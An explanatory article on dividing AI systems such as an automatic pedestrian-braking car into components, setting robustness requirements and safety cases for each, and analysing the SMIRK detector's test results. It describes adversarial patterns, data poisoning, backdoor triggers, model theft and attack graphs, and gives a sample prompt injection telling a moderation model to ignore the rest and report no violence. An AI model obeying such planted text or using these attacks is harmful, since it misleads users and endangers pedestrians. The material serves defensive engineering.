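# Dividing AI systems into components and setting robustness requirements for each

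## The parts of an AI system and what a requirement on a part says

An AI system consists of one or more machine-learning models and the hardware, software and working procedures around them. (The EU's AI Act has its own legal definition.) The system has to cope with bad weather and worn sensors, and often with people who want it to fail, so engineers divide it into components and set a robustness requirement for each. A component is a part that has its own inputs, outputs and task, and that engineers can specify and test separately. An interface is the point where one component passes data or commands to another. Allocation means deciding which component must meet which share of a requirement on the whole system.

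The work is necessary because someone can alter an image, a file or a sentence to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, and nobody knows how to remove this weakness. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* advises designers to assume that their model is vulnerable and to secure the system around it. The harm from a wrong output depends on the other parts of the system. A car may brake just as early if its detector misses a pedestrian in one video frame out of thirty, but it will not brake if the detector misses the pedestrian in every frame and nothing else on board can detect people.

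### The parts of a braking car

In a car that brakes by itself for pedestrians, a camera behind the windscreen records frames. Preparation software crops, rescales and brightness-corrects each frame. The model, a neural network trained on labelled street scenes, turns the frame into a list of boxes, each with a score for how likely it is to contain a person. Output processing drops the boxes with low scores and joins the rest into tracks across frames. Decision logic, which is ordinary program code, compares a track's distance with the car's speed and sends a brake command if a collision seems imminent. The brake is the actuator. The driver hears a warning and can override the system.

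Four more parts exist before the car reaches the road: the training data, the training code, any third-party model the manufacturer started from, and the channel for sending updates. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) also separates the training environment from the operation environment. The separation is incomplete because data from daily use may flow back into later training, and then an attacker on the road can reach both environments.

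The table gives one way in and one countermeasure for each part. Real lists are much longer.

| Part | One way in for an attacker | One measure at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | A false figure that a projector throws onto the road | A second kind of sensor, such as radar, as a cross-check |
| Input preparation | A known flaw in an image-processing library | Prompt patches, and a check on the size and format of each frame |
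| Model | A printed pattern on clothing that hides the wearer | Training on examples of such patterns (adversarial training) |
| Output processing | A false score threshold in a settings file | Write protection for the file |
| Decision logic | An input that leads one model to pass invalid data to the next | Code that rejects impossible values and falls back to a safe action |
| Brake | A forged command on the car's internal network | Authentication of every command |
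| Driver | Repeated false alarms, until the driver switches the function off | A limit on the false-alarm rate |
| Training data | Wrongly labelled pictures in a public dataset | Records of where each picture came from |
| Training code | Malicious code in an open-source library | A review of outside libraries before use |
| Third-party model | A hidden trigger that survives further training | Known suppliers, and tests for known triggers |
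| Update channel | A substitute model file | A digital signature that the car checks before installing |

How finely to divide a system is a matter of judgement. A division is useful where engineers can check what passes between the parts. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, count fifteen parts in the systems that companies use to train and serve models, including the labelling process and the store of old model versions.

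Many of the attacks in the table need no knowledge of machine learning. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Martinez and colleagues, lists examples such as swapping the saved model file, changing the threshold at which the system acts, and editing data on its way to the model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing for the US Air Force, warns that ordinary attacks on software and networks may be a larger risk than new attacks on machine learning. The countermeasure for third-party models is probably the weakest in the table, since nobody can test for every possible trigger. Practitioners seem to be concerned about this gap. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, by Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), drew 43 audit requirements from the research literature,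 then added one on outside components and supply chains after 128 practitioners commented on the list.

### Types of attack

An evasion attack alters an input while a model is in use so that the model gives a wrong output. In the notation of *Security and Privacy*, the attacker has a model *f*, an ordinary input *x* and a desired output *o*, and searches for a change δ, small enough that people barely notice it, for which *f*(*x* + δ) = *o*. The search is fastest when the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate which way to change each pixel. Without them, an attacker can query the model repeatedly and keep whatever changes help. On a public road, nobody can edit the camera's pixels directly, so the attacker has to make a physical object that the camera will see. The printed pattern in the table comes from an experiment with a T-shirt that hid its wearer from a person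 detector.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data from which the model learns. The aim may be to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally until a trigger, such as a particular sticker, appears in view. To steal a model, an attacker sends it many inputs, records the answers and trains a copy on them. The copy is useful in itself, and the attacker can also test attacks on it before using them on the original. This helps because an input that fools one model often fools another with the same task, a property called transferability.

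Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. For example, a user of an image-sharing site could write, in small letters on a violent picture, an instruction to ignore the rest of the text and report no violence. The braking car has no language model, so it isn't exposed to this attack.

*Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021) adds the sponge attack, which uses inputs that take a model unusually long to process. This type matters more for a brake than for most products, because a correct output may arrive after the car has hit someone. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives the US standards institute's full taxonomy of attacks and countermeasures.

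### Natural and adversarial robustness

Natural robustness means that a component keeps its performance when its inputs vary without anyone intending harm. Adversarial robustness means that it does so when someone chooses inputs or training data to cause failure. Engineers have decent tools for natural robustness. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) sort the problems that affect a car camera into five groups: differences between manufactured units, ageing, wear and dirt from use, the environment, and interference from the rest of the car, such as the curve of the windscreen. They give each problem two or three states and list the combinations that can occur within each group. The group for wear and dirt alone has 108 combinations. Combining all five lists gives about 80 million situations,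 and they leave picking out the critical ones to future work.

One entry in the table is "malicious attacks", with the states true and false. Two states may be enough to describe a misaligned lens, but they leave out nearly everything a tester needs to know about an attack, because the damage depends on what the attacker knows and can change.

Attacks also differ statistically from natural disturbances such as rain and glare. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats a model's fragility as a fault in the requirements, as aviation engineers do with fragile software. On this view, abnormal and extreme inputs belong in the operational design domain (the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as road type, speed and weather) and in the distribution of inputs over which engineers calculate a failure rate. That seems right for rain and glare, but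 an attacker does not draw inputs at random. If one clothing pattern in a million defeats the detector, random sampling would put the failure rate at one in a million, but an attacker who wears that pattern would defeat the detector every time.

### The six elements of a requirement

A tester cannot check the requirement "The model shall be robust", yet published commitments are worded much like it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's promise that its models will "robustly" resist manipulation, because the promise gives no precise threshold and doesn't describe the attackers. Standards have the same problem. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), the existing European standard on neural networks describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no product can do. The paper replaces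 the word with two questions: robustness of what, and robustness to what? Owotogbe and colleagues also ask for the object under assessment, a test procedure and a criterion for passing. With a threat model and a responsible person, a usable requirement on a component has six elements.

The property in a requirement is the behaviour that has to stay stable, and Tamponi and colleagues show that it differs between products. A video filter for children should let almost nothing harmful through, even if it blocks some good films. A shoplifting detector may raise false alerts as long as it catches most thieves. The requirement also includes the operating conditions, which Shahbeigi and colleagues argue belong in the same sentence as the property because a performance figure means little without them.

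The threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. It is easy to overestimate or underestimate the attacker. The National Academies found that existing research considers attacks with unimpeded access to the model, which are unlikely to be practical against a well-defended military system. In the same chapter, they acknowledge that attacks can transfer between models, so an attacker can practise on a similar model that is easier to get. A sensible threat model for the car may therefore assume an attacker with a great deal of knowledge and very little access.

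The threshold is the number that separates a pass from a fail, the test produces the result that is compared with it, and the responsible person has to act on that result. The example below rewrites the earlier vague demand using a requirement from Shahbeigi and colleagues on detecting people 50 metres before a crossing. All other figures are invented for illustration.

> The *property* is that the detector shall report people on or near a crossing, with a position error below half a metre, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing. The *operating conditions* are daylight or street lighting, a dry road or moderate rain, speeds up to 50 km/h and no heavy scratches on the lens. In the *threat model*, the attacker wants the detector to miss a person. He has a copy of the model, knows its defences and can print any pattern on clothing, but he cannot touch the car, its software or its training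 data. The *threshold* is at most 1 miss in 100 approaches without an attack and 5 in 100 with one. For the *test*, testers from outside the development team run 300 approaches with plain dummies and 60 with patterns they have designed against this detector and its defences. The detector passes if it has no misses. The *person responsible* is the supplier's head of perception, who signs the result and can stop the release.

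The threshold determines how many trials the test needs. A detector that misses 5 people in 100 has just under a 5 per cent chance (0.95⁵⁹) of getting through 59 independent trials without a miss, so 59 trials without a miss support the limit of 5 in 100 at the customary 95 per cent confidence. For the limit of 1 in 100, the same calculation gives 299 trials. In the attack trials, the result holds only for the patterns that these testers came up with. The requirement therefore specifies an adaptive attack, which the testers design with knowledge of the defence, though a more skilled team may still break the detector later.

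The example is a component-level test, which judges one part by its own outputs, in this case the reported positions. A system-level test judges the assembled car by what it does, in this case whether it stops in time. A detector can fail the component test at 50 metres while the car still stops safely, because the detector picks up the person at 40. It can also pass while the car hits someone because the brake command came late. The two kinds of result can differ widely, as experiments with altered traffic signs have shown. The National Academies describe testing the AI component alone, then inside the larger system, then with the system in operation. Each step gives an attacker more points of entry. They also suggest testing a monitor, a component that watches the model for odd behaviour, by deliberately making the model fail with a simulated backdoor and checking whether the monitor reports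 it.

Certifiers of security products do not yet accept that anyone can write such requirements well. *SoK* (2026), a review of how products fail under the international Common Criteria scheme, explains why. A conventional claim lists, for example, the permitted key sizes, and the tester checks each one. A model's behaviour is learned, so there is no such list to check, and people discover its characteristic failures only after they occur. *SoK* therefore treats what a requirement on a classifier should claim, and how to check it, as an open problem. The six elements limit the claim to stated attackers and conditions, so a failure outside those limits at least shows which assumption was wrong, but they do not solve the problem. In the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues, 81 per cent of the ratings were favourable, but nobody has yet measured how the requirements perform in real audits, so there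 is no proof that they help auditors catch more faults.

### Secure systems with insecure parts

If no test can show that a model is safe from every attack, the rest of the system has to provide some of the protection. Computer security has long relied on the principle that a secure system can contain insecure parts. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed products with millions of users, with full access to them, and applied this principle to machine learning in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. They measure success by the work factor, the effort an attack requires, an idea from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Defenders try to raise that effort until the attack is no longer worthwhile.

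Some findings favour the defender. Attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew all the code and the model's parameters, so a system can stop responding after several suspicious inputs. This defence suits an online service better than a car, which has to keep detecting pedestrians even after several suspicious frames. Physical attack objects also worked inconsistently on video. The model's output fluctuated from frame to frame, and a system can use those fluctuations to detect an attack.

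Vulnerabilities often came from the way program code combined the outputs of several models. When the first model fails to reject an invalid input, the next one works on data outside its valid range, and the error grows. Making each model more accurate does not fix this problem.

Redundancy has a similar limitation, because redundant parts can fail on the same inputs. Suppose two detectors each miss one attacked pedestrian in ten. Both miss the same pedestrian once in a hundred cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if the same pattern defeats both, in which case the second detector adds nothing. Evtimov and colleagues recommend models that check each other, but they list as an open question whether one input can fool both a model and the model checking it.

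They give four reasons why standard security practice fits machine learning badly:

- Input checks. A web form can reject forbidden characters, but no simple rule separates a real road sign from a printed picture of one. The big image collections do not label the difference, and a second model that learns to make the distinction can probably be fooled too.
- Testing. Security experts like to publish a design so that outsiders can find its flaws. Publishing a model hands attackers the parameters that make evasion cheapest. Testing in private is hard as well, because even the smallest unit, the model itself, is too complex for anyone to reason through its corner cases.
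- Updates. Code further down the line often expects a model's outputs to follow a certain pattern, so a new model can break it. In some products the old version had to keep running beside the new one until enough new data had accumulated, and known holes stayed open in the meantime. The researchers' advice is to leave the model alone and put defences around it that engineers can replace quickly.
- Sharing of flaws. Conventional software has a public database of known vulnerabilities. The researchers called for a similar one for the failures of models.

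All this comes from one team's experience, and the team names no products and gives no failure rates. That experience shows that these problems occur in large commercial systems, but not how often.

### Finding where an attack can travel

Before engineers can place defences around a model, they need to know which routes lead to it. One way to find them is architectural risk analysis, which examines a system's design rather than individual lines of code. The analyst draws the components and the flows of information between them, asks what could go wrong at each component, and then considers the system as a whole. McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020), in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, did this for a generic system with nine components and found 78 risks. Evasion and poisoning head their top ten. The tenth risk is that an attacker gets between the system and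 the world and changes the outputs, without touching the model. Several of the ten, such as a model memorising its training data, need no attacker. The team includes them because they believe a fragile system cannot be secure.

Unlike a list of risks, an attack graph shows how exploiting one weakness lets an attacker exploit the next. Its nodes are facts about the system, the steps an attacker can take, and the capabilities those steps give the attacker. A step requires all of its preconditions, but any one of several steps may be enough to gain a capability. Bitton and colleagues extended an existing attack-graph tool to cover machine learning and ran it on a small example network in which the attacker's goal is to make the model produce a wrong output.

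The tool found two routes. On the first, the attacker poses as a customer, queries the prediction service and finds an evasion input by trial. On the second, he breaks into the web server, uses a flaw in the database behind it to alter the training data, and waits for the next retraining. The risk of a route is its impact multiplied by its likelihood, and the likelihood is the product of the values for its steps:

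- Evasion: 0.61 × 0.33 ≈ 0.20
- Poisoning: 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.10

The last factor in each line is the impact. Poisoning does twice the damage but needs three successes in a row, so the method ranks evasion as the more urgent problem. The graph can also be used to estimate the effect of a repair. Evasion has a likelihood of 0.61 and poisoning about 0.15, so the rule for alternative routes gives a likelihood of 0.61 + 0.15 − 0.61 × 0.15 ≈ 0.67 that at least one succeeds. Fixing the database would lower this only to 0.61, because the evasion route uses no conventional software flaw. A limit on queries would act on that route.

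The numbers are less trustworthy than the graph itself, because the step values are fixed scores for high, medium and low difficulty rather than counts of real attacks, and the multiplication treats the steps as independent. Newer work applies the method to other kinds of system. *ATAG* (2025) uses attack graphs for assistants that combine a language model with memory and tools, and *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) tracks delayed and missing data through the graph as well as false data. The example network's graph ends at the model's wrong output, so for the braking car the analyst would have to extend it through output processing and decision logic to the brake.

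## How a hazard becomes numbers for a pedestrian detector

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. It resembles the braking car described above, but it has a radar as well as a camera, and anyone can download its code, data and safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe how their team of Swedish researchers and companies derived numerical limits for the detector from two hazards. They followed a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

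The team deliberately kept the task easy. The car drives on single-lane country roads at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. It meets at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. Even so, the method required 34 separate documents, datasets and test results.

### From two hazards to two requirements

Carmakers have two main safety standards for this work. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough, for example when an intact camera and model fail to recognise a person.

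Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain the usual procedure under ISO 26262 in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. Engineers identify hazards, rate their risk from A to D, set a safety goal for each hazard, and refine the goals into hardware and software requirements. Each requirement inherits the rating of its goal. The rating determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test a part, but it is not an error rate.

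The procedure assumes that engineers can specify each part completely, which nobody can do for "recognise a pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki calculate that only about half of the standard's verification and testing methods remain usable without a specification. Training pictures cannot replace the specification, because they cover a limited number of cases and may include few dangerous ones. Numerical limits on the detector's errors partly make up for the missing specification.

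The SMIRK team found two hazards. The car may fail to detect a pedestrian, who is then likely to die, although the driver can still brake. The car may also brake for no reason, which the team calls ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver cannot counteract it.

A single system requirement covers both hazards: the car shall start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team derived two requirements for the recognition component from it. The first, based on the "if", is to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar reports less than four seconds to a collision. The second, based on the "only if", is to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. The two are in tension, since a component that never reported a pedestrian would meet the second but fail the first.

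Both duties begin after the radar detects something. The published requirements set no numerical limit for the radar itself, so none of the limits that follow cover a pedestrian the radar misses.

### Every part can prevent braking

When the radar picks up an object, a short program calculates the time to collision from the relative speed. If less than four seconds remain, the latest camera image goes to the detector. The detector is YOLOv5, a widely used neural network, which the team trained on simulated pedestrians.

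If the detector reports a person, an anomaly detector checks the same part of the image. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Because it has learned only from the training images, it reconstructs unfamiliar things badly. SMIRK rejects an object when the reconstruction error exceeds a fixed value. The team first gave the autoencoder whole images, but the background obscured the difference between a person and a simple shape such as a cone, so it now receives only the area around the detected object.

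A rule engine then removes physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. Finally, the brake manager sends the braking command, which in this version is always for full force. The requirements apply to the recognition component, which consists of the detector, the anomaly detector, the rule engine and the code that connects them.

The car brakes only if the radar, the detector, the anomaly detector and the rule engine all agree. Each additional check can reduce ghost braking but can also make the system miss more pedestrians, and the system cannot brake for a person the detector has missed. The team accepts this risk because a rejected detection leaves the driver in control. That is reasonable if the driver is attentive, though Hawkins and colleagues warn that people tend to rely too much on automation.

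A common design under the functional safety standards puts an independent monitor next to the machine-learning component. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020), the monitor then carries the strict safety rating, and the machine-learning component needs only ordinary quality management. Engineers must first rule out causes that could make both fail together. SMIRK's anomaly detector would probably not qualify as such a monitor, because it guards only against ghost braking and was trained on the same images as the pedestrian detector.

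It does not check objects closer than 10 metres, because it could not reliably tell cylinders from people at that range. Once it rejects an object, the object stays rejected, whatever later images show.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS has six stages, and each ends with a written argument that becomes part of the safety case. When developers find a problem in one stage, they go back to an earlier one.

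1. *Scope.* Engineers decide which system safety requirements the machine-learning component must help to meet. They take account of the other parts and of people, since a second sensor or an alert driver can reduce what the component has to achieve. At this stage the requirements do not mention machine learning.
2. *Requirements.* Engineers translate these duties into quantities that they can measure on a model. In one of the guidance's examples, "identify a pedestrian" becomes a limit on the box that the model draws, which may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole person. Experts then review the list. In SMIRK's case, the review added two requirements, on the size and the appearance of pedestrians.
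3. *Data.* The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and developers divide them into three sets, for development, internal tests and final verification. The SMIRK team simulated 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and 100 with five geometric shapes. Each figure appears in one set only. The detector learned from two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and the verification set contains a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker.
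4. *Learning.* Developers train the model and try it on the internal test set.
5. *Verification.* Testers check the model on data that had no influence on its training. For SMIRK, engineers from a company that had not worked on the model led this stage.
6. *Deployment.* Engineers install the model in the complete system and test it there.

### The performance limits and the component tests

The six performance requirements apply to people on or near the road who are less than four seconds away according to the radar. The table lists four of these requirements, with the results on the verification set.

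| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five consecutive frames with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component must also locate each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres and process ten images per second. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and the slowest image in the system tests took 52 of the available 100 milliseconds to process.

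The accuracy figures are misleadingly low because the team divided the correct detections by all images, including almost 6,000 without a pedestrian. The full component recognised 98 per cent of the images that show a pedestrian within 80 metres. The separate limit for 50 metres is still useful because, without it, a detector could reach 93 per cent overall and make most of its mistakes close to the car.

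The detector alone exceeds the limit on false detections. A detection counts as correct only if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box is at least half of the area they cover together. About half of the false detections were pyramids. Most of the others were children in badly fitting boxes. Braking would have been right for these children, so a false detection in this test does not always mean ghost braking. The anomaly detector rejected every geometric shape and brought the rate well below the limit.

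It also rejected real people, which raised the number of frames with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The component still meets the 7 per cent limit, but it now breaks the five-frame rule as the team wrote it. In their results, Borg and colleagues compare the 2.3 per cent with a limit of 3 per cent instead of 1 and report a pass, without explaining the difference.

### Robustness under named conditions

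The four robustness requirements apply within 50 metres and are worded without numbers. The component shall perform as required in every situation within the operational design domain, and it shall identify pedestrians whatever their upright pose, size or appearance.

Shahbeigi and colleagues object to a separate list of this kind, which AMLAS also uses. They want the operating conditions in the same sentence as the performance figure. In their proposal, each performance requirement refers to a numbered entry in a table of conditions. The first entry is a camera without defects, and later entries add scratches, dirt or misalignment. Together the entries should cover every condition in which the system has to work. Testers would then report a result for each entry, so a poor result would be visible even if the average were good.

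SMIRK's results show why it is useful to check the limits for each type of pedestrian. Borg and colleagues treat children as the most difficult group and show that the limits hold for them. The published counts point to a different problem, which the paper does not discuss. The anomaly detector rejected 2,762 frames in which the detector had correctly found a pedestrian, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these show the construction worker. He appears in roughly 29,000 frames within that distance, so the component missed him in 8 to 9 per cent of them. That is above the 7 per cent limit, which the component meets comfortably on average.

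The anomaly detector is meant to reject unfamiliar objects, and it probably rejected the construction worker because nobody in the training set wore work clothes. A requirement of the form "at most 7 per cent misses within 50 metres for people in work clothes" would have exposed the failure, which the wording "whatever their appearance" did not. Shahbeigi and colleagues have not yet tried their proposal on a real system, and it depends on somebody thinking to put work clothes on the list.

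### Tests of the whole car

In the last stage, the team tested the recognition component inside the simulated car. The possible starting points, distances, figures, speeds and walking directions give 2,430 combinations. The team selected 25 scenarios, intended to include every pair of values at least once, and added 13 with geometric shapes. It then reran the scenarios, randomly changing their numerical values by up to 10 per cent.

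The car never braked for a shape. In all 25 pedestrian scenarios it began to brake at the first possible frame, and in 23 it avoided a collision. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and hit him at almost full speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. Both count as passes because the requirement is to start braking. A better detector would not have helped in either case, because recognition was immediate.

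The construction worker appears in four of the 25 scenarios, and the car braked for him each time, so the system test missed a weakness that the component test revealed. The system test is also much smaller. Even if the 25 scenarios and their 25 altered versions were random samples of real emergencies, 50 runs without a failure to brake would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the car fails to brake in at most about 6 in 100 emergencies.

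### Do the numbers fit together?

The distances roughly match the four-second trigger. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, close to the 80 metres in the requirements. If the pedestrian runs towards the car at 15 km/h, the trigger comes at 94 metres, a distance at which none of the performance limits applies yet.

The miss rates match less well. The safety case does not check them against each other, and the calculations below are this reference's own. If the component misses each frame independently with probability *p*, the probability of more than one miss in five frames is

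1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴.

For *p* = 0.07 this gives about 4.2 per cent, but the five-frame rule allows only 1 per cent. To meet the rule, the miss rate per frame must be at most about 3.3 per cent. Even the looser limit of 3 per cent in the results would require a miss rate of at most about 5.8 per cent. A component with the maximum allowed miss rate of 7 per cent can therefore fail the five-frame rule.

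Real misses are not independent, and how they cluster greatly affects how many sequences break the rule. Suppose again that the component misses 7 per cent of frames. If the misses are evenly spaced, about one in every 14 frames, no sequence of five contains two misses, so none breaks the rule. If they come in isolated pairs of neighbouring frames, each pair falls within four overlapping sequences, and about 14 per cent of sequences break the rule. If they come in long runs, about 7 per cent do.

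SMIRK's misses cluster within sequences. With the anomaly detector, the component missed 2,972 of the 152,186 frames that show a pedestrian within 80 metres (just under 2 per cent). If the misses were independent, that rate would spoil about 0.37 per cent of the sequences. The measured figure is 2.3 per cent, about six times as high, as one would expect if a particular set of clothes causes most of the misses.

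Clustered misses also make a collision more likely. Suppose the car travels at 70 km/h and brakes at 8 m/s², a plausible value for a dry road. It then needs 24 of the 78 available metres to stop. Over the other 54 metres, the camera captures about 28 frames in which a detection would still be early enough. If each frame had an independent 7 per cent chance of a miss, the component would practically never miss all 28. But if a pedestrian's clothes cause a miss in every frame, the car does not brake at all. SMIRK's rule on rejected objects adds to the danger, because one wrong rejection before braking starts prevents all later frames from triggering the brakes.

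A component that misses one pedestrian in a hundred from beginning to end, and detects all the others, still passes the five-frame rule because it fails in only 1 per cent of sequences. A limit on the share of approaches in which the component recognises the pedestrian too late would match the hazard more closely.

### The origin of the 93 per cent

The 93 per cent figure comes from an example performance requirement in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues did not derive it from an acceptable number of accidents, and could hardly have done so, because their system requirement contains no such number. Hawkins and colleagues ask for system requirements that state how much risk is acceptable, based for instance on an existing system or on the views of experts and users. The words "if and only if" in Borg and colleagues' requirement allow no failures, so there is no acceptable failure rate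 to divide among the parts.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows how to work down from a system target, using the example of an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. Specialists go through the data flows between the robot's components using a list of guide words, such as "too late" and "wrong value", and note the causes and consequences of each deviation. They connect these into chains of events. In one, the robot misclassifies an object and ends up too close to the equipment it is inspecting.

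The chains then form a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the system. An OR gate means that one failure is enough, and an AND gate means that several must happen together. Engineers set a tolerable probability for the system failure at the top of the tree and try different ways of allocating it to the parts until they find a practical one, and the probability allocated to the model becomes its target.

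As a made-up example, suppose a regulator accepts that a car using SMIRK fails to brake in 1 emergency out of 100. A failure in any one part can prevent braking, so the parts are joined by an OR gate, and their failure probabilities, when small, roughly add up. The 1 per cent could then be split into 0.2 per cent for the radar, 0.1 per cent for the brake and 0.7 per cent for the recognition component.

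These are shares of emergencies, and the matching limit per frame depends on how misses cluster. With 28 usable frames and independent misses, the component could miss almost 84 per cent of frames, since 0.838²⁸ is about 0.007. If it misses some pedestrians in every frame and always detects the others, the limit is 0.7 per cent. Both figures leave out the rule that a rejected object stays rejected. SMIRK's limit of 7 per cent might therefore be far too strict or ten times too lenient.

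Borg and colleagues reply in part to this criticism. They checked the 93 per cent figure in a feasibility study and again in the system tests, and they adapted earlier requirements, which made their results comparable with earlier work. Dong and colleagues admit that there is no accepted way to set the target at the top of the tree. They suggest using human performance as the benchmark, but note that data on how safely divers and remote operators do the robot's job may be lacking. A borrowed figure is acceptable for a demonstration in a simulator, but it is not evidence of how many people a real car would hit.

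A target also needs a suitable measurement. Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs of a classifier into small cells. For each cell *i* they estimate the probability Op*ᵢ* that an input in normal use falls into it, and the share λ*ᵢ* of inputs in the cell that the model gets wrong. The overall probability of an error is then

λ = Σ Op*ᵢ* λ*ᵢ*.

Errors in common situations count for more than errors in rare ones. For photographs, there are far too many cells to evaluate them all, so the researchers evaluate a sample. Like any failure rate from random sampling, the result is a poor guide to performance under deliberate attack, because the weights describe ordinary use.

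### A requirement for attacks

SMIRK has no requirement on deliberate attacks. Borg and colleagues gave security a low priority because ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but excludes such attacks. This seems fair for software that only runs in a simulator. They also see good reasons to treat safety and security together in real cars, and plan to study attacks on SMIRK. They could have included attacks under AMLAS, because Hawkins and colleagues count a security requirement as a safety requirement if it affects how dangerous the model's output can be.

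Two further standards now cover this work. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in vehicles. It is the place for limits on missed pedestrians and the data needed to meet them. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers cybersecurity. Engineers using it list what an attacker could damage, trace the possible attack routes, and rate how feasible and how harmful each attack would be, including any injuries.

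Both standards are relevant to a printed pattern that hides its wearer from a detector, as in the T-shirt experiment. Security engineers are responsible for the threat analysis, but the attacker touches no network or software, and the fix is probably a change to the training data or the model, which other people maintain. Somebody has to turn the threat analysis into a requirement on the recognition component.

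For SMIRK, such a requirement should cover the anomaly detector as well as the detector. An attacker does not have to hide from the detector if he can make a pedestrian look unfamiliar in a single frame, and ordinary work clothes already had that effect in thousands of frames. The figures in this example are invented:

> The *property* is that the recognition component shall report an upright pedestrian to the brake manager at least 1.5 seconds before the predicted collision. The *operating conditions* are those of SMIRK's operational design domain. In the *threat model*, the attacker wants to keep the car from braking. The attacker has copies of the detector and the anomaly detector and can put any printed pattern on the pedestrian's clothes, but cannot change the car or its data. The *threshold* is at most 2 late or missing reports in 100 approaches. For the *test*, the verification team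 designs patterns against both networks and runs 149 approaches, all of which the component must pass. The *person responsible* is the head of verification, who can stop the release.

The threshold is based on approaches because an average over frames could obscure clustered misses. The 149 approaches are easy to run in a simulator, but a pattern that works on a simulated coat may fail on a real one, or vice versa.

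Meeting the requirement could make SMIRK worse in other respects. The easiest way to pass would be to let the anomaly detector accept stranger objects, but this would bring back ghost braking. The team would therefore have to repeat the tests with geometric shapes after every change. Training on altered images can also make a detector perform worse on ordinary ones. When Dong and colleagues used this training on a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, the detector's average precision on ordinary test images fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that a loss of this size can make a detector less reliable overall, even though it resists altered images better.

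## What attacked traffic signs do to the detector and to the car

SMIRK's developers never attacked their detector, so their tests don't show what a pattern designed to fool it would do to the car. Researchers have shown that a sticker can hide a stop sign from a detector and that a poster can make a detector report a sign that does not exist. Whether the car then drives through the junction without stopping or brakes unnecessarily depends on the parts after the detector: the tracker, the planning software, the brakes and, in some cars on sale, a memory for signs.

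For years most researchers tested only the detector. In 2022 Shen, Wang and colleagues examined 63 attacks and defences for self-driving vehicles in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*. Researchers had measured the effect on a component for 90.5 per cent of them and on a whole vehicle, real or simulated, for 25.4 per cent; some did both. For camera-based object detection, the share with a whole-vehicle test was only 7.4 per cent. By contrast, every study of attacks on drones in an earlier survey included a whole-system test. One reason for the difference is that a suitable test car costs about $250,000.

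### Missed signs and a car that stopped anyway

Several members of the same team then measured how much the difference matters. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested five pairings of three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) with four detectors. They printed full-size stop signs with the attack patterns and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, along the path a car would take. They then ran the detectors on the videos to get a detection rate for each of nine distance ranges.

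A driving simulator then used these rates. It generated detections from the stop sign's true position, and a program randomly deleted them as often as the real detector had missed the real sign at that distance. The tracking, planning and control software ran on the remaining detections.

The most effective attack hid the sign from the detector in 71.2 per cent of frames, averaged over the nine ranges. The average for all five pairings was about 45 per cent. Yet the car never crossed the stop line in the main test, which ran each pairing ten times at each speed of 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

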